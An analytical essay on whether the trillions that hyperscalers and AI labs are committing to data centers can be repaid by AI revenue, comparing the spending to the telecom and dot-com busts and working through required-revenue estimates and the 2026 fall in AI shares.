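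Mims's 2024 argument was about revenue arriving late. Late revenue is more dangerous for chips than it was for fiber-optic cable, because even a chip that lasts seven years won't stay usable as long as fiber did while companies wait for customers.

### Who is paying

The strongest objection to the telecom comparison is that the hyperscalers are far more profitable than the fiber companies ever were. Level 3 had little other income to fall back on if its network failed. Microsoft made nearly $134 billion in profit in its latest fiscal year and generated almost $183 billion in cash from its operations. Amazon has income from its stores, and Alphabet and Meta have income from advertising. If AI disappoints, shareholders could lose a lot of money without any of these companies coming close to bankruptcy.

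This reply was stronger in 2025 than it is now. One reader of Mims's August column wondered whether the four companies would reach their limit at $200 billion a quarter, and guessed that this would happen in 2027. The companies' 2026 plans already average $185 billion a quarter. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that four of the five biggest spenders (Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX) had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, with Microsoft the only exception. A company with negative free cash flow can still be profitable, but it has to cover the shortfall from savings, by borrowing, or by selling shares.

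By late October 2026, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had also committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending, according to a Bloomberg count described in Stanciuc's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (2026). 凤凰网's *3万亿美元AI豪赌* (2026) reports that about $1.3 trillion of this is for leases and $1.9 trillion is for other purchases. Alphabet's share is over $1 trillion, nearly eight times what it was a year earlier. Meta's is over $800 billion, and slightly less than half of that is for data-center leases that haven't started yet, some of which run for 30 years.

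The $3 trillion includes spending on things other than AI, such as some of Meta's consumer hardware and content licences at Alphabet and Amazon, and the companies don't all define commitments the same way. Still, 30 years is a long lease for a building whose contents may need replacing every four or five years. If demand disappoints, a company that funds its capital spending from its own cash flow can reduce that spending the next year, but it can't easily get out of a lease it has already signed.

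Some of the borrowing is indirect. Kedrosky described to Krugman how outside investors put money into a separate company, called a special purpose vehicle, which holds a data center for a tech company to use. The investors receive income from the tech company's payments. They trust Meta or Google to keep paying, so they have little reason to care whether the data center is useful. If the tech company leaves early, some contracts require it to pay roughly the present value of the remaining rent, and the lender can put that money into another data center. Kedrosky expects this to lead to overbuilding. The arrangement reminded Krugman of 2008, when investors had thought their securities were safe because the insurer AIG backed them.

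Circular financing makes demand harder to judge. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI lab and the lab spends it on the chipmaker's products, the chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales even though none of the money came from AI users. In September 2025, Nvidia announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI would fill its new data centers with Nvidia's chips. Kedrosky saw such deals as Nvidia's way of keeping competitors out, with the side effect that demand looks larger than it is. He didn't think they were dishonest. The chips are used, and the sales may prove sound if a lab later finds enough paying customers.

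The arrangement is most fragile where a company with modest cash depends on an unprofitable customer. OpenAI agreed in 2025 to pay Oracle an average of about $60 billion a year for computing, IEEE ComSoc reports. OpenAI's revenue was about $13 billion that year, and its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to $40 billion a year. Oracle's free cash flow turned negative before Alphabet's or Meta's did. Oracle expects it to recover in 2028, helped by suppliers that finance its purchases and customers that pay in advance.

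## Whether revenue can repay the investment

Oracle's recovery, like everyone else's, depends on customers eventually paying enough for AI. Mims estimated how much they would need to pay in *When AI Hype Meets AI Reality: A Reckoning in 6 Charts* (November 14, 2025). He asked whether anyone could build all the planned data centers, and whether the products running in them would earn back the cost. Describing the column, he said that AI revenue was growing fast but the companies were in "a game of chicken." Presumably he meant that each company would be better off if its rivals stopped spending, but none wanted to stop first.

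### Whether anyone can build the data centers

Jim Schneider, an analyst at Goldman Sachs, told Mims that effectively "infinite" money was available for new data centers. By October 2025, US data centers that were built, under construction, planned or stalled had a combined capacity of more than 80 gigawatts. A gigawatt is about what a large nuclear reactor produces. Much of that capacity may never be built, because developers at the planning stage are still securing land and permits. Frank Louthan of the investment bank Raymond James saw "kind of a gold rush mentality" among landowners who hadn't understood the risks and still had to find a power supply, a fiber connection and a tenant.

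Equipment was harder to get than money. Schneider said there was a shortage of transformers, the house-sized boxes that connect buildings to the power grid. GE Vernova, one of the biggest American makers of power equipment, had sold nearly all its output through 2028. Its chief executive, Scott Strazik, thought the industry would need 10 or 15 years, not five, to meet the projected US demand for electricity.

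Schneider therefore expected less construction than many other forecasters did. He still projected that the world's data-center capacity would grow 54%, from 70.8 gigawatts in mid-2025 to 109.2 at the end of 2027.

Shortages can hurt or help a data center's owner. Chips lose part of their useful life while they wait for an electrical transformer. If they last five years and spend the first waiting, they have to earn about a third more in each remaining year to give investors a 10% return. But shortages keep rents high for owners whose data centers are already running. Anthropic's expensive short-term rentals in the third quarter of 2026 suggest that demand still exceeded supply almost a year after Mims's column. Mims concluded that the industry should "at least adjust the timetable," which seems right, though the same delays also made a sudden glut less likely.

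### How much revenue would be enough

Analysts at JPMorgan projected $5 trillion of worldwide investment in AI infrastructure through 2030, after allowing for physical limits. They calculated that AI products would have to bring in an additional $650 billion a year, indefinitely, to give investors a 10% return. That is about $35 a month from every iPhone owner in the world. Mims compared the $650 billion with OpenAI's revenue of about $20 billion a year, which must be an annualized figure, since the company took in $13 billion in 2025.

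The $650 billion estimate may well be too low. A 10% return on $5 trillion is $500 billion a year, which leaves $150 billion for electricity, staff and new chips. If only half of the $5 trillion were spent on chips that last five years, replacing them would cost $500 billion a year. Mims doesn't give JPMorgan's assumptions about running costs and replacement, and the analysts may have defined revenue in a way that avoids this problem.

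A simpler calculation uses explicit assumptions about the margin, the return and the life of the investment. The revenue a company needs each year is its yearly capital cost divided by its margin, the share of revenue left after running costs. Like a mortgage payment, the yearly capital cost is a fixed amount that covers both repayment of the original money and interest on the outstanding balance. For an investment K, a return r and a life of n years, it is K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n).

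The four biggest spenders plan to invest a little over $700 billion in 2026. Recovering that amount over five years at a 10% return takes about $185 billion a year. If half of revenue is left after running costs, customers have to pay about $370 billion a year. The table gives the required revenue under other assumptions.

| Life of the assets | 30% margin | 50% margin | 70% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
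| 3 years | $938 billion | $563 billion | $402 billion |
| 5 years | $616 billion | $369 billion | $264 billion |
| 7 years | $479 billion | $288 billion | $205 billion |

Five years is a fair average life for a data center's assets. If 65% of the money buys chips that last four years and the rest buys buildings and power equipment that last twenty, the yearly capital cost is $172 billion, close to the $185 billion above. Raising the required return from 10% to 15% adds only 13% to the $185 billion.

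The margin is much harder to guess. The critic Gary Marcus, whom Mims quoted in 2024, expects price wars to keep it low and compares AI companies to airlines, as Ma (2026) reports in *Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines*. An airline's thin profit margin is calculated after the cost of its planes, so it differs from the margin in the table. But price wars reduce both, and a drop in the table's margin from 50% to 30% raises the required revenue by two-thirds.

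These figures cover a single year of spending. If companies invest $700 billion every year, by the fifth year they are paying for five sets of equipment at once. The capital cost reaches $923 billion a year, which requires about $1.85 trillion in annual revenue at a 50% margin.

This is close to an estimate by Bain, which said in 2025 that AI would need $2 trillion of yearly revenue by 2030. Bain assumed less investment, about $500 billion a year, but reasoned that cloud companies can sustain capital spending of only about a quarter of their revenue. JPMorgan's $650 billion is about a third of either figure. Much of the public disagreement over how much AI needs to earn probably comes from whether people count one year's equipment or all of it, and whether they include the cost of replacing it.

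### How much revenue there is

Revenue has grown faster than most forecasters expected. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events, predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026. The two companies reached $100 billion by July, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Forecasters also underestimated revenue growth in 2025, according to AI Futures' *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. But Todd thinks his own forecast of $225 billion for the leading labs by the end of 2026 may be too high.

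Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, for a combined total of about $131 billion. Much less money has come in so far. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026), and $17 billion in the third quarter, or about $33 billion in nine months.

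The two labs also count sales through cloud companies differently. Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that OpenAI's $50 billion would be about $70 billion under Anthropic's method.

Other companies sell AI too. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) cites an estimate that the whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year in August. That is a little over half of the $370 billion needed to repay one year's investment, and about a ninth of the $1.85 trillion needed to sustain it. Revenue would grow from $200 billion to $1.85 trillion in about two years if it tripled every year, a little over three years if it doubled every year, and five and a half years if it grew by 50% a year.

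The case for investing therefore depends heavily on how long the present growth lasts. You and Bye distinguish growth from better models, which can continue as long as the models keep improving, from growth as more people adopt existing models, which usually slows after a few years. They think the jump in 2026 may have been a one-time effect of coding agents becoming good enough to use, much as revenue jumped after ChatGPT launched and then grew more slowly. Further jumps would need AI to become good enough at other kinds of office work.

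Anthropic's revenue growth has already slowed, from 144% between the first and second quarters of 2026 to 47% between the second and third, Nolan reported. The company warns in its filing that growth may slow sharply, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026). Still, its annualized revenue rose from $65 billion in July to $81 billion in October, and at that pace it would more than double in a year.

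OpenAI's annualized revenue was roughly the same in November as two months earlier, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). That was about 20% below the company's own target, as Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. The report partly blamed the poor reception of OpenAI's latest model, and Google was gaining market share at the time. So the plateau may reflect OpenAI's own problems more than weak demand for AI.

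Anthropic has promised to spend as if its growth will continue. EconoTimes reports that the company has $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of this by the end of 2030. That averages more than $100 billion a year, well above its current annualized revenue.

### Why the comparison is inexact

Some of the $700 billion pays for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. If a third of the spending is unrelated to AI, the yearly AI revenue needed to repay the investment at a 50% margin falls from $370 billion to about $246 billion. A $200 billion market is not far short of that.

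The hyperscalers can also profit from AI without selling it. If Meta uses AI to choose better advertisements, it earns more from advertisers and reports no AI revenue. A cloud company may win a customer with its AI services and then sell that customer ordinary storage. Estimates of the AI market can easily miss both kinds of income, which makes the investment look worse than it is.

Double counting makes AI revenue look larger than it is. Suppose a customer pays a lab $100 and the lab pays a cloud company $60 to run the model. Together the two companies report $160 of revenue, but the customer has paid only $100. This problem could affect a chart in Mims's column that shows a best-case forecast by Raymond James, in which revenue from AI cloud services grows almost ninefold by 2030. Some of that revenue comes from the labs, which can keep paying only if their own customers or investors supply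 the money.

### Whether customers gain enough to keep paying

In 2026, companies that had adopted AI early began to raise doubts too. Bain surveyed 951 large companies and concluded that the technology worked but that savings were well below projections, according to Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026). Most of the companies still planned to spend more. An executive at Uber, which capped its employees' AI spending, said the cost was getting "harder to justify" because the company could see no clear link between tokens used and better features for its customers.

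Some AI use had no value. Amazon ranked employees by how many tokens they used, then shut the ranking down because employees were giving the AI throwaway tasks to climb it. AI suppliers earn as much from such tasks as from useful ones, but that revenue lasts only until customers notice the waste.

Broader surveys suggest that adoption has spread further than profits have. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, including more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). But in McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was unchanged at 37%.

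McKinsey's figure is discouraging, but less so than it first appears. A company that saves money with AI may have to pass the savings on to its customers because its rivals are saving too. Its profit then doesn't change, but it would fall behind if it stopped paying for AI. The survey also counts companies rather than measuring how much each one gained, so a few very large gains would hardly affect the figure. The figure does suggest that most companies now paying for AI are doing so for reasons other than a visible rise in profit, and spending of that kind is easier to cut in a bad year.

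American employers spend about $15 trillion a year on pay and benefits. If AI companies had to earn their $370 billion entirely by making those workers more productive, and customers paid them a quarter of what they gained, a rough calculation shows that workers would have to become about 10% more productive. To earn $1.85 trillion, the gain would have to be nearly 50%. Sales abroad and to consumers would lower both figures, perhaps by a lot. But if AI makes people only "marginally more productive," as Mims wrote in January 2026, customers could be happy with it and still not pay enough to sustain $700 billion of investment every year.

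### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

Many investors seem to have developed similar doubts by autumn 2026. In *Has the AI Bubble Already Burst?* (2026), James Mackintosh, another Journal columnist, compared the fall in technology shares with the end of the dot-com boom. He took companies that were prominent then and still exist, and measured how far each had dropped from its high for the year.

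| Company | Fall in 2000 | Fall in 2026, to late November |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | 60% | 64% |
| Oracle | 37% | 60% |
| Cisco | 52% | 30% |
| Micron | 63% | 53% |
| Qualcomm | 54% | 42% |
| Seagate | 37% | 60% |
| Nvidia | 62% | 48% |

The average fall was 52% for 2000 and 51% for 2026. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell almost 15% from its high in 2000 and 12% in 2026. In both years, investors moved money from technology into safer industries.

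The resemblance is striking, but the list understates how bad the crash after 2000 was because it leaves out companies that went bankrupt. Some of the 2026 falls also followed very large gains. Chip and memory stocks had risen by more than 1,000% in a year, according to Axios' *The business of AI's 4 harsh realities* (2026). A share that rises 1,000% and then halves is still worth five and a half times its original price.

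Mackintosh pointed to a big difference between the dot-com crash and the 2026 fall. The dot-com crash led to a recession, which hurt companies that had little to do with the internet and brought another deep fall in shares in 2001. No recession had followed the 2026 fall by the time he wrote.

Share prices also respond to things other than AI's prospects. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), reported that investors were worried about financing and returns, and about whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data-center construction. Nvidia fell 8% on December 4 after news of OpenAI's stalled revenue, but its chief executive had also faced a Senate hearing the day before.

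The fall shows that investors became less willing to pay for distant profits. It doesn't show that customers were leaving or that the data centers will fail to earn back their cost, since investors can overpay for shares in a company whose projects are sound. 凤凰网's *AI会重蹈互联网泡沫覆辙吗？* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares dropped below their offering price on the fourth day of trading, but Forlini reported that they were 45% above it by December 4. The company's long-term revenue prospects couldn't have changed that much in a few weeks.

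Lower share prices can still do harm by making it harder to raise money. OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round in early December even after reducing both the amount and its target valuation. It expected to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and had about $130 billion on its balance sheet, so it was in no immediate danger.

The best argument against the dot-com comparison is that AI has paying customers on a scale that most internet companies of 2000 never had. OpenAI and Anthropic more than quadrupled their combined annualized revenue in 2026, from $30 billion to about $131 billion, while AI shares were crashing. 凤凰网 adds that the companies doing most of the building can postpone projects if demand falls short, and may be able to sell a data center or find another tenant for it.

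That flexibility helps the hyperscalers more than their suppliers. When a hyperscaler postpones a data center, its chip suppliers lose the order, and a company trying to sell a data center in a downturn may find that its usual buyers are also selling. Telecom suppliers had real orders in 2000 too. American investment in communications equipment rose from about $62 billion in 1996 to $135 billion in 2000, then shrank for several quarters in a row, according to ifeng.com (凤凰网).
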